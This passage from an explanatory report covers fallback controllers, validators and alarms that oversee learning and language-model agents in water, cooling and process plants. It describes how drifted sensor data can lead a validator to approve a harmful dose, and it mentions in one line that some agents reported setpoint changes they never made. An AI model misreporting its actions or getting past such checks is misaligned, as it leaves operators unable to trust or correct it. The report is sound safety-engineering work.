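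This failure and the held dose have the same cause. In general, a fallback that reads the suspect sensor, or continues actions based on its readings, carries over any fault in that sensor.

It can be hard to spot that a fallback has inherited a sensor error. In one of the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, the sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the one in the common supply pipe. The limit in the pipe was 45 °F, and the agent learned to give the chillers a setpoint of 47 °F, which produced a pipe reading of 45 °F. If the chiller sensors were at fault and a fallback held that setpoint while a technician recalibrated them, the water would then come out at 47 °F, 2 °F above the limit. If the pipe sensor was at fault, the water had been too warm all along, and the agent's apparent correction was a mistake.

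A simulated copy of the plant can also inherit a sensor fault. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes using a digital twin, a virtual model updated with live sensor data, to test an agent's policy before it controls a data centre's cooling. This can expose a poor policy, but if a sensor drifts slowly, the updates could pull the twin towards the false readings, and a poor policy might then pass the test.

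The remedy is a fallback that uses a separate source of information. When missing data leave one of Saad Saoud's controllers without a usable estimate of carbon dioxide, it increases ventilation once a zone is at least half full. Occupancy is a rough guide to air quality, but a fault in the carbon dioxide sensor does not affect it. At the water works, a fixed dose could rely on a flow meter, and a PID controller could use a second analyser of a different type.

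Even with a good sensor, a controller that has been idle for a year may perform badly. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that PID controllers need frequent retuning in plants whose behaviour changes over time. Ali and colleagues say that engineers often tune them only once, when they commission the building. The works should therefore run its fallback regularly, while the analyser is known to be accurate, and correct the tuning before an emergency.

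### Manual control and controlled shutdown

Manual control needs a trained operator, time, and a measurement that does not depend on the analyser, but it lets a person deal with a fault nobody planned for. An operator who relies on the display sees a normal reading of 1.0 and has no reason to change the dose, while one who tests the water by hand finds 0.4 and adds 0.6 mg/L. Between tests, manual control is a fixed dose and has the same weakness when consumption changes. CISA also warns that reliance on AI can erode the skills people need to run equipment by hand, so manual control may get worse the longer the agent performs well.

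A controlled shutdown protects against faults that no available controller can handle. It needs a harmless final state and a safe order of steps to reach it. At the works, stopping the dosing pump first would send unprotected water to customers. Closing the outlet first is better, but the town then depends on stored water until the tank runs dry.

The table compares the options on day 30, once each has taken effect.

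| Option | True level if the water consumes 1.0 mg/L | True level if it consumes 1.5 mg/L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, within 0.2 of the current dose | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent, within 0.2 of the original dose | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Last dose held at 1.4 | 0.4 | none |
| Fixed dose of 2.0, scaled to flow | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| PID controller on the drifting analyser | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PID controller on an accurate second analyser | 1.0 | 1.0 |
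| Manual control, after a hand test | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dosing stopped, water still flowing | none | none |

The PID controller's result at the higher consumption complicates the rule about inherited faults. Even on the drifting analyser, the controller leaves 0.4 mg/L, almost as much as the fixed dose, because a biased analyser still responds to real changes. If consumption reached 2.0, the controller would still leave 0.4 mg/L, while the fixed dose would leave nothing.

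A works without a second analyser can use this by letting the old one raise the dose above 2.0 mg/L but never lower it. At a consumption of 2.0 mg/L, the controller would raise the dose to 2.4 mg/L, leaving a level of 0.4 mg/L. The dose also needs a ceiling, say 3.0 mg/L, in case the analyser fails completely and reads zero. At normal consumption, that ceiling would leave a level of 2.0 mg/L, half the upper hard limit. The fault can still affect the dose, but only by raising it, and there is plenty of room below the upper limit.

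### When stopping is itself a hazard

A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state when something breaks. A gas burner is the usual example, because a spring can close the fuel valve when the power fails, and an unlit burner is harmless in the short run. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a failure, perhaps with lower performance. This usually costs more because it requires a second way of doing the job, such as a standby pump with its own power supply.

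Water supply belongs mostly in the second group. People need water for drinking, sanitation and firefighting, and the US rules described earlier let states forbid an automatic shut-off for such reasons. A power grid is similar. Disconnecting a generator can protect the machine, but supply and demand must match at every moment, so other generators must make up the loss or customers, including hospitals and waterworks, lose power.

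In a data centre, a state that is safe for one part can be a failure for another. Le, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* that most servers halt automatically when they get too hot. One server in their test facility halts when its inlet air reaches 45 °C. Halting protects the hardware but interrupts the service, so the cooling has to be fail-operational to keep the servers from having to halt. Zhang and colleagues report that nearly a fifth of high-impact outages cost more than $1 million, a risk that often leads operators to design and run data centres conservatively.

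Fail-operational modes usually work only for a limited time. The fixed dose of 2.0 mg/L is enough until consumption passes 1.8 mg/L, which could take an hour in a storm or never happen in a dry month. A design should state how long the fallback can run unattended and under what conditions, because after that somebody has to take a sample and adjust the dose.

### Cautious about which hazard?

A fallback mode is conservative only with respect to a particular hazard. Le and colleagues studied a case where caution about one hazard makes another worse. Their tropical facility cools servers with outside air, which saves energy but brings in corrosive particles and gases. Above a relative humidity of about 65%, many of these contaminants absorb moisture and form pastes and acids that damage the circuits. The outside air averages about 71% relative humidity.

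The plant can lower the relative humidity with little energy by mixing in some of the hot air that leaves the servers, since warmer air can hold more moisture. Warming air from 27 to 30 °C, for instance, lowers a relative humidity of 71% to about 60%. But it also reduces the margin against overheating. On a day at the local record of 37 °C, the same 3 °C would bring the air to 40 °C, the highest temperature at which many modern servers are meant to run reliably. A cooling coil can remove the extra heat, but running it uses the energy that the design was supposed to save.

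A fallback that recirculates as much hot air as possible reduces the risk of corrosion but increases the risk of overheating. Admitting only outside air does the reverse. Corrosion generally takes far longer to do harm than overheating takes to halt a server, so a fallback that runs for a few hours should probably favour the lower temperature. The choice is less clear for one that runs for a whole rainy season.

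The same conflict arises with chlorine. If germs were the only concern, the works would raise the fallback dose from 2.0 to 3.0 mg/L. This would keep the chlorine level above 0.2 mg/L for any consumption up to 2.8 mg/L, and the level could never exceed the upper limit of 4.0 mg/L. But the higher dose uses 50% more chlorine, gives the water a stronger taste, and produces more of the by-products that chlorine forms with organic matter, some of which US rules limit separately. It may be the more cautious choice if the analyser is faulty for one night, but it may not be if the fault lasts three months.

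### The DeepMind, Google and Trane trials

The trials that Luo and colleagues published in 2022 are among the best-documented cases of a learning agent with a conventional fallback in working buildings. DeepMind and Google supplied the agent, and Trane, which makes building management systems, supplied the rule-based controller. At each of the two sites, control alternated between the agent and the rules, usually a day at a time, for three months. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. Energy use was about 9% lower under the agent at one site and 13% lower at the other. The comparison was fairly strict, because engineers had already tuned the rules while preparing the buildings for the agent.

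Both sites used a modified building management system that could switch between the two controllers. The rules were in charge by default. The agent sent recommendations, and the system ignored them until an operator turned on a switch. After that, control could return to the rules in three ways:

- automatically, if the agent exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount;
- automatically, if the agent produced no action at all, because of a software bug or because its limits contradicted one another;
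- manually, if either the research team or Trane was uncomfortable with the recommendations.

After a manual return, Trane had to turn the switch on again before the agent could resume. The second trigger was necessary because the agent had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measured quantities, and sometimes no action satisfied them all.

Sensor drift was not on this list, although the researchers observed it on site. Their software automatically checked for some data faults, such as missing measurements. People found other faults only by watching the agent closely or noticing that it had lost control of the plant. A return to the rules could therefore be the first sign of a bad sensor. But a drifting sensor would not have triggered that return if every measured quantity stayed within its limits.

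The rules broke the measured limits about as often as the agent did, partly because some of those limits were too tight. Falling back to them gave the plant a familiar controller but no assurance that it would correct the breach that caused the switch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout. It also notes that the agent adjusted the targets of a trusted controller instead of running the equipment directly.

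### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several learning agents now directly control a more hazardous process, the removal of acid gases at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa, the automation company that built the agents, trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to its existing control system so that they could rely on the plant's safety functions. The plant initially used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity, according to the companies involved, which were still evaluating the system. The announcement does not explain when the agents lose control or what replaces them. It lists a large drop in manual intervention as a benefit, but operators also get out of practice when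 they intervene less.

Evidence from data centres is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach on a real cooling system and cut energy use by up to 4.09% while meeting the service requirements. In their approach, both experts and the digital twin verify policies. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from an agent in a production data centre. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

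The hotel agent has not yet controlled a real valve. It runs in shadow mode on 104 units, and Ali and colleagues say they have no measured results for comfort or energy. Under their fallback design, the agent can take control after at least five hours in shadow mode if its predicted rate of violations is below 0.40, or if an operator promotes it. It loses control automatically when the measured rate reaches 0.60. Drift that the agent had hidden would not raise the measured rate.

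### What caution costs

During fallback, the plant loses the savings the agent would have made. An agent that saves 13% when in control saves only 10.4% overall if the plant spends a fifth of its time in fallback. Luo and colleagues found that their agent saved more on cool days with low demand than on hot days with high demand, when the equipment had to run near full capacity anyway, so an hour of fallback lost smaller savings in a heatwave than in autumn.

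At the water works, the slow return to full authority after a trip limits the agent's use much more than the switch itself. The agent spends at least six hours without control, then a week giving advice and two weeks operating within narrow limits. If one spurious trip occurs every 30 days, the agent has full authority for fewer than nine of those days. A manager who bought it to save chlorine would soon ask why it has full authority so little of the time.

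Widening the tolerance band is the easiest way to reduce spurious trips, but it leaves less chlorine in the water if the dosing pump fails while the analyser reads high. Suppose the works lowers the bottom of the band from 0.8 to 0.6 mg/L. With weekly hand samples, the analyser can read up to 0.27 mg/L too high, so if the pump begins to fail, the true level could be 0.33 mg/L when the reading reaches 0.6. It would then fall to 0.03 mg/L before the standby pump took effect. The works would see savings in its next chlorine bill, while the harm would occur only when a failing pump coincided with a drifting analyser, so the wider band could look like a success for years.

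Some limits are too tight. Luo and colleagues found several times that the rule-based controller had taken actions that the agent's limits forbade, and they worked with Trane to relax those limits. This was justified because the plant already ran that way under the trusted controller. A monthly bill is not evidence that a limit is too tight. Before widening the band, the works should recalculate the switching point with the new figure and get approval from someone whose budget does not benefit from the change.

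Plants have better ways to reduce the losses from time in fallback. More frequent hand samples lower the possible sensor error, which allows a wider band with the same margin. A second analyser prevents some spurious trips and lets the fallback follow changes in the river. Improving the fallback also helps directly, since the plant loses only the difference in performance between the two controllers. On the heating network in Darmstadt, the rules outperformed the agent, so nothing was lost by running in fallback.

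## Language-model agents that propose a recovery before the fallback takes over

A fixed fallback suits the faults its designers anticipated. Restoring the chlorine dose to 2.0 mg/L is a good response to a drifting analyser but does nothing about a leak in the dosing line. An operator with the drawings and procedures might find a better remedy for the leak. Researchers at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg have tried using a language model to find such remedies. The model proposes a recovery, separate software checks it, and the fallback takes over only if no proposal passes in time.

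### The proposal loop

The most general description is in Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*. In slightly simplified notation, each attempt has three steps:

prompt = Φ(x, f, R(K, x, f), h)

a ~ π(prompt)

verdict = V(x, a, K, M)

Here x is the state of the plant, f describes the detected fault, and K is a store of plant knowledge, such as which pump feeds which tank. R retrieves the parts of K relevant to the fault, h holds the reasons for earlier rejections, and Φ assembles everything into a prompt. The language model π outputs a proposed action a. The sign ~ means the output is partly random. The validator V tests the action against M, which is either a set of plant rules or a simulation.

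If the validator accepts the action, the control system carries it out. If not, the validator adds its reason to h and the loop repeats. If the loop reaches its limit on attempts or time, an engineered fallback takes over. Conventional controllers keep running the pumps and valves throughout. The language model cannot act without the validator's approval, but no person has to approve the action, so the system depends heavily on the validator.

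In the earlier example of the failing dosing pump, the chlorine level falls by 0.01 mg/L per minute however high the setpoint is. The language model might first propose raising the setpoint to 3.0 mg/L. A simulation would show the level still falling to 0.2 mg/L, and the validator would reject the proposal and report that the pump is already at its limit. The model might then propose starting the standby pump, which the validator would accept.

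Vyas and colleagues recommend feedback that names the limit, the size of the breach and the equipment involved. They also suggest limiting how often the same kind of failure may recur, instead of just counting attempts. An earlier experiment in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) shows why repeated failures need a limit. Language models had to find routes from a faulty state to normal operation in random state machines. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five corrections. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, did so for only 30% of the largest machines. Most corrections repeated a route the model had already tried, although the prompt told it to avoid those.

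The step after the retry budget runs out needs as much care as the loop itself. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety system that shuts the plant down or calls an operator when no valid action emerges. But in the pseudocode for the experiment, the step labelled "fallback" sends the current action to the plant even though the validator has just rejected it. This is harmless in a simulated mixing unit, but it would defeat the purpose of the validator in a waterworks.

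### Checking against rules or a simulation

| | Rule-based validation | Simulation-based validation |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | Equipment that does not exist, forbidden changes of state, values outside their permitted range | Permitted actions that would not work, such as a temperature target the cooling cannot reach |
| Misses | How the plant responds over time, and anything the rules leave out | Faults missing from the simulation, errors in its starting state, and harm after the simulated period |
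| Costs | Almost no computing time, so many attempts are affordable | Often a minute or more per decision, so few attempts are affordable, and an accurate simulation of the plant |

Rules work well for checking a choice between a few discrete options, such as which pump to run. A change of setpoint is better checked in a simulation, because a value within the permitted range can still have a bad result. For example, raising the failing pump's setpoint to 3.0 mg/L would pass any sensible range check. Many recoveries need both methods, with rules to check the change of operating mode and a simulation to check the new setpoints.

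### The mixing module and the reactor

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiments, which tested GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini on two simulated plants, with ten runs for each fault. The first plant simulates a laboratory mixing module that fills three tanks and then empties them into a fourth. When a fault blocks the usual route through the main pump, the language model has to choose the bypass and switch on the right pumps and valves.

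The second plant is a chemical reactor in which three PID controllers regulate temperature, liquid level and inflow. Here the language model proposes new setpoints for the controllers, and the validator tests them in a simulation. After five failed corrections, a deterministic fallback takes over.

| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing module | Pump failure | 10/10 | 10/10 |
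| Mixing module | Weakened pump | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Mixing module | Clogging | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing module | Sensor fault | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Mixing module | Leak | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10/10 | 4/10 |

For the mixing module, Vyas and colleagues report totals of 60 out of 60 for GPT-4.1-mini, with a mean time of 32.7 seconds, and 51 out of 60 for GPT-4o-mini, with a mean of 40.7 seconds. Each model had ten runs on each of five faults, and on these GPT-4.1-mini scored 50 out of 50 and GPT-4o-mini 41 out of 50. The totals probably also include ten fault-free runs per model, which the paper mentions separately, because ten more successes for each model would give exactly 60 and 51.

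In the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23, with mean times of 51.9 and 43.3 seconds. The paper's discussion at one point gives GPT-4.1-mini's success rate as 100% across all scenarios, but the model failed two fouling runs. In a failed reactor run, the language model did not produce an acceptable action within its budget and the fallback took over, so the plant may still have been safe.

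The sensor fault is the closest to drift. It left the normal route usable, so the correct response was to carry on, but GPT-4o-mini often switched to the bypass. Only a third of the runs that needed correction recovered. With the weakened pump, the model chose the right operating state but also turned on the pump it was supposed to avoid. With the stuck cooling valve, no run that needed correction recovered. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can correct occasional slips but cannot make up for the model misjudging where the fault is.

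One response to fouling was more useful. As deposits reduced the reactor's cooling, the cooling valve opened further until it reached its limit. The language model then lowered the inflow, which reduced the heat from the reaction and kept the plant running at lower output, a trade-off an operator might well have made too.

These results are encouraging but support only modest claims. If the true success rate were 69%, ten successes in ten runs would still occur about one time in 40. Repeating one scenario also tests consistency more than the range of faults the design can handle. All the runs were simulated, and Vyas and colleagues told the agents where the fault was. At the water works, most of the difficulty is in finding out that the analyser is at fault, and restoring the last confirmed dose after that hardly requires a language model.

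Both models are also old by late 2026, since OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini in 2025. GPT-4.1-mini's better overall score suggests newer models could make fewer of these mistakes.

### A newer test with five kinds of validation

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, used GPT-5 nano and three small open models on a larger simulated plant, where a reactor feeds a distillation column. The plant has eight conventional control loops, 22 alarms and 11 protective interlocks that the agents cannot bypass. Each of the 20 scenarios contains up to three simultaneous faults. In five of them, a pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, which is a fixed error rather than a drift.

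This time the agents had to work from an uncertain diagnosis. In the main series, a simple program compared the symptoms with a catalogue of faults. It ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios and among the top three in all of them.

Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 scenarios. The table shows how many stops remained in the main series.

| Validation | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
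|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a check that the command is executable | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by a second call to the same language model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| The same rules plus a simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

For three of the four language models, the kind of validation made little difference. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be due to chance. The fourth model, Llama, improved greatly with the rules, possibly because the form it had to fill in guided it towards a usable command.

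Validation mattered more in a separate series, where GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped 9 times without validation, 11 times with review by a language model, and 5 times with either the simulation or the rules. In one scenario, a drum at the top of the column was leaking. The unvalidated agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster and stopped the plant after about 23 minutes, instead of the 46 minutes it would have run with no agent.

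Using a second language-model call to check the first looks like a poor substitute for a physical or rule-based check, because both calls may make the same mistakes.

### What the delay costs

The OperAItor results don't account for decision time, because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant during each decision. With GPT-5 nano, a decision took an average of 8 seconds without validation, 28 seconds with rules and 118 seconds with the simulation. Mistral, running on a local computer, averaged 405 seconds with the simulation. The fastest fault stops the plant 6.9 minutes after it begins, and detecting it took 2 minutes in a separate test. This leaves 294 seconds for a decision, so an average Mistral decision would have come too late on a running plant.

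In a small hardware experiment in 2025, Vyas and Mercangöz used GPT-3.5 to control two laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. Each decision took an average of 34 seconds on the real heaters and 12 seconds in simulation. The real temperatures kept changing while GPT-3.5 computed its answers, so the answers no longer fit the heaters' current state and needed more corrections. GPT-3.5's average temperature error was about a third larger than that of a PID controller.

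At the chlorine works, with weekly hand samples, the switching point is 0.77 mg/L and the tolerance band ends at 0.8 mg/L. If chlorine falls by 0.01 mg/L per minute, the 0.03 mg/L difference leaves three minutes for planning. GPT-5 nano with a simulation would finish in that time on average, while Mistral would need more than twice as long. It is safer to start the fallback immediately and let the language model look for an improvement while the fallback runs. Planning time then affects only how soon performance recovers.

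### Simulations that start from a drifted reading

A simulation has to start from the plant's current state, which a real water works can only estimate from its sensor readings. In OperAItor, the simulation started from the true state and used the same equations as the simulated plant. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test errors in the starting state.

Consider day 30 of the original drift, with a reading of 1.0 mg/L, a true level of 0.4 and a dose of 1.4. Like the retrained agent described earlier, a simulation that adjusts itself to the readings infers a consumption of 0.4 mg/L instead of 1.0. It then evaluates two proposals:

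| Proposal | Predicted level (mg/L) | True result (mg/L) | Verdict with a band of 0.8 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dose at 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | accept |
| Restore the dose to 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | reject |

The validator approves the harmful action and rejects the correct one. Its feedback makes matters worse, because a language model told that a level of 1.6 is too high would probably propose a lower dose. The highest dose that could pass is 1.6, which leaves a true level of 0.6. If the model instead kept proposing a dose of 2.0 until its attempts ran out, the fixed-dose fallback would take over and restore the correct dose.

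Fixing the consumption at 1.0 mg/L in the simulation helps only if the simulation runs long enough. OperAItor simulates 30 minutes. In the two-hour mixing tank, with a dose of 1.4, the simulated level would fall from 1.0 to 0.87 in that time, which is still inside the band, so the validator would accept the dose. After six hours the level would be 0.43, and the validator would reject the dose. A fixed consumption would also lead to wrong verdicts whenever the river really changed.

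Rules have a similar weakness. Before a setpoint change, OperAItor's rules require a check that the measurement has been verified, but the record of trusted evidence comes from the plant's current measurements. If the verification uses the same drifting analyser, the false reading is accepted as evidence.

The validator therefore needs information that does not come from the suspect sensor. A fresh hand sample or a second analyser of a different type would give the simulation a correct starting level. To predict what happens next, the validator also needs independent measurements of the river's organic matter and of the chlorine the pump delivers.

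Without a fresh sample, the validator can still test a range of starting levels. If the last passed sample was on day 0, the analyser could be wrong by 0.13 + (0.02 × 30) = 0.73 mg/L. The true level could be anywhere from 0.27 to 1.4 mg/L, since it cannot exceed the dose. Keeping the dose at 1.4 might leave only 0.27, well below the 0.5 the works needs in case the pump fails. Restoring 2.0 mg/L would give a level between 0.87 and 2.0, both of which are safe. The validator would now approve the right action, provided it tests against the hard limits with a margin instead of the narrow tolerance band. Vyas and colleagues recommend validating with bounds on the uncertainty for plants with noisy sensors or an inaccurate simulation.

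### Unlisted faults and fixed rules

The best argument for using a language model is that nobody can list every fault in advance. The model can combine a written procedure, a pipe diagram and an unusual set of alarms into a response that no engineer programmed. It can also explain its proposal in words an operator can check, and engineers can add a new pump to the plant information it uses without redesigning the controller.

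The experiments have not yet tested this argument properly, because the researchers chose and programmed every fault. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can check an action only against faults that somebody has modelled. Simulation-based validation is therefore least reliable for truly new faults, where the language model could help most.

Many of the listed faults have simple remedies. In OperAItor, eight of the 18 scenarios that stopped without an agent included a failed pump that a standby pump could replace, and had no leaking drum or lost cooling. A fixed rule that starts the standby pump might have prevented most of those stops, but Vyas and Mercangöz compared their agents only with no intervention. Most agent configurations failed in seven other scenarios, which had a leaking drum or lost cooling. In four of these, no single permitted action they evaluated would have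 kept the plant within its limits, so calling for help or shutting down was the sensible response. The remaining three scenarios had slow faults, including one with only the faulty pressure sensor, and in these a language model might have done clearly better than a simple rule.

Preparing the plant knowledge these agents need is also expensive. OperAItor's has 680 entries and 1,157 links for one simulated plant, and Vyas and colleagues call this kind of work the dominant cost of deployment. The format of the plant description also affects accuracy. GPT-4o got all 15 expected actions right when Gill and colleagues described their mixing unit in ordinary language, compared with 12 when the prompt contained the unit's simulation code.

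Vyas and colleagues' tutorial advises against the design in three situations:

- existing rules already cover the problem, so the language model would only be looking up an answer;
- the plant must react within milliseconds;
- the possible faults are few enough for a fixed response to each.

The first and third apply to the chlorine works. It has one dose to set, a short list of likely faults and a fallback that fits in a few lines of PLC code. A language model would be more useful there as an adviser, suggesting why the analyser and hand sample differ or which valve to inspect. That role fits CISA's warning against leaving safety decisions to language models. In 2025 Vyas and Mercangöz themselves expected such agents to begin as advisers in non-critical roles before anyone gave them control.

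## Alerts to operators and the handover of control

The fallback controller can hold the chlorine level for a limited time, but someone still has to test the water, repair the analyser and correct the dose if the river changes. The safety switch therefore depends on an operator who trusts its alerts and can still run the plant without the agent.

### Which changes of state need an alarm

Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) defines an alarm as an alert that needs a timely response. By this definition, three of the five messages at the hypothetical plant are alarms.

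| Event | Notice | Who receives it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect state, reading outside the band | Mark on the screen and log entry | Operator on duty | None |
| Suspect state, dose has moved | Low-priority alarm | Operator on duty | Hand sample within 4 hours |
| Conservative mode begins | Medium-priority alarm | Operator on duty, copy to the instrument technician | Hand test within 1 hour |
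| Fallback fails | High-priority alarm | Operator on duty and shift supervisor | Take over the dose within 10 minutes |
| Agent returns, advice only | Message | Operator on duty and the engineer responsible for the agent | None |

A reading outside the band does not trigger an alarm because the switch resolves the doubt about it within about four minutes. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the process respond. A failed fallback is the most urgent case because, if dosing stops completely, the level leaving the two-hour mixing tank falls from 1.0 to 0.2 mg/L in about an hour.

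### A model alert

On day 7 of the original drift, the analyser fails its weekly check and the switch enters the conservative mode. A useful alarm would read:

```
CHLORINE ANALYSER DOUBTFUL. AGENT NO LONGER SETS THE DOSE.

WHY     Analyser reads 1.00 mg/L. Hand sample at 09:00 gave 0.86.
        The gap is 0.14 and the tolerance is 0.13.
        The agent has cut the dose from 2.00 to 1.86 in 7 days.
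DONE    At 09:10 the fallback restored the dose to 2.00 mg/L,
        scaled to flow.
LIMITS  The fallback cannot follow changes in the river. If the water
        consumes more than 1.8 mg/L, chlorine falls below 0.2.
DO      Check the test kit against a standard and test the water
        by 10:10. Then test every 4 hours, or hourly in heavy rain.
EXPECT  The analyser will climb to about 1.14. Do not cut the dose.
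IF NOT  With no test result by 10:10, the dose rises to 3.00.
```

An operator who received only the alert "anomaly detected" would open the display, find a reading of 1.00 in the middle of the band, and reasonably conclude that the alarm was false. The operator might later see the reading climb towards 1.14 and cut the dose, which would undo the fallback's correction.

The message needs a fixed template that the PLC fills from its own records. A language model could write a smoother message, but the Korean agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. An operator has no time to check whether the "done" line is true.

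### Why most drift alarms could be false

A large plant has a problem that the small works does not. Suppose it has 200 sensors, of which 100 drift in a year, and software tests each sensor every hour. The test detects 95% of real drifts and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of tests on healthy sensors. These figures look good, but:

- 200 sensors × 8,760 hours = 1,752,000 tests a year
- 1,752,000 × 0.1% = about 1,750 false alarms
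- 100 × 95% = 95 true alarms

Only 95 of about 1,850 alarms, or 5%, are true. The operators get about five false alarms a day and one true alarm every four days. A perfect detection rate would add only five true alarms. CISA therefore advises plants to compare the false positives they expect with the base rate of true positives.

One way to reduce false alarms is persistence, which means alerting the operator only after a sensor fails two tests in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of two false failures in a row is one in a million, which leaves about two false alarms a year. Real drift lasts for days, so the plant still detects it, about an hour later than it would with a single test.

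But a sensor's errors tend to persist. If half of all false results continue into the next test, the roughly 1,750 false results form about 876 episodes averaging two tests each. Half of these episodes last long enough to raise an alarm.

Grouping combines alarms with a probable common cause into one message. It does little to reduce the number of messages from independent errors, which rarely coincide, but works well when a bad batch of reagent affects ten analysers at once. The table assumes that false alarms occur in groups of ten and that real drifts occur one at a time.

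| Rule | False alarms a year | True alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at every failed test | 1,752 | 95 | 5% |
| Two failures in a row, independent errors | 2 | 95 | 98% |
| Two failures in a row, half of false results continue | 438 | 95 | 18% |
| Grouping, false alarms in tens | 175 | 95 | 35% |

A plant that assumed errors were independent when it calculated the benefit of persistence would expect about two false alarms a year but get more than one a day. Before relying on the second row, the plant should measure how long false results last. Grouping can also hide a second, unrelated fault, so the combined message should list every sensor it covers.

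### Alarm floods and the standards

Industry has three main references on alarms. The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued its standard ISA-18.2 in 2009, updated it in 2016 and has begun a third revision. The International Electrotechnical Commission adopted it as IEC 62682, and IEC (2022) is the second edition. EEMUA, an association of equipment users, publishes the guide *Alarm Systems* (2024), usually called EEMUA 191, which is in its fourth edition.

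The IChemE Safety Centre collected benchmarks from the editions available in 2021. The benchmarks apply to each operator's console in a large plant with a central control room.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per 10 minutes in steady operation | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
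| Stale alarms, active for a day or so | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The guide also suggests giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

These numbers are conventions more than experimental results. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three publications set the manageable maximum at 12 alarms an hour, and such targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees. Many plants have missed these targets. Reising and Montgomery (2005) surveyed 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals and found that only about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation.

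The targets also don't reveal the base-rate problem. One alarm per ten minutes is about 52,600 a year, and the 200 sensors produce only 1,850 drift alarms, so the plant could meet every target in the table while 19 out of 20 drift alarms were false. The plant needs to separately record how many drift alarms a technician later confirmed.

An alarm flood is more likely when one component serves many sensors. If a gateway fails, all 200 readings go stale within minutes and could raise 200 alarms, 20 times the flood threshold. One message naming the gateway would be more useful. Alarms also have to suit the plant's operating mode, which is called state-based alarming. At the water works, an alarm to correct a high analyser reading makes no sense once the switch has marked the analyser as doubtful. According to the consultancy exida, the US Chemical Safety Board listed the lack of state-based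 alarming, and of a process for deciding which alarms were needed, among the factors in a 2018 gas-well blowout in Oklahoma that killed five workers.

The conservative mode can create a stale alarm, since a replacement analyser may take weeks to arrive. Once the operator has responded, the works should turn the alarm into a permanent mark on the display and raise a new alarm for each overdue hand test. Operators may shelve an alarm, which hides it for a limited time, but shelving must never release the latch that keeps the agent from taking control.

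### Software that sorts the alarms

AI could check alarms before they reach a person, but small trials can overstate its performance. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a language-model agent that raises alarms about industrial equipment. In 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, the agent gave one false alarm and one redundant one, but on an annotated dataset with more frequent faults, it produced meaningful alarms 75% of the time.

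One false alarm in 20 tests is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%. At a 5% rate, hourly tests of 200 sensors would give about 240 false alarms a day. The researchers expected more false alarms if the agent ran for longer on healthy data.

Sorting can also silence a genuine alarm. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) uses labelled alarms from intensive care to choose a sorting rule with a statistical bound on this error. A 5% bound held in most development tests, and the rule silenced 1.5% of genuine alarms. The method has to correct for every candidate rule it considers, so if it tries too many, it may be unable to certify any. When the researchers first narrowed the candidates on separate data, the method certified a rule in 8 of 15 data splits, up from 1 of 15.

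At the plant with 200 sensors, silencing 1.5% of 95 true alarms would mean missing one or two more drifts a year. The small works could not use the method, because its CUSUM gives a false alarm only about every 15 months and collecting a hundred labelled examples would take more than a century.

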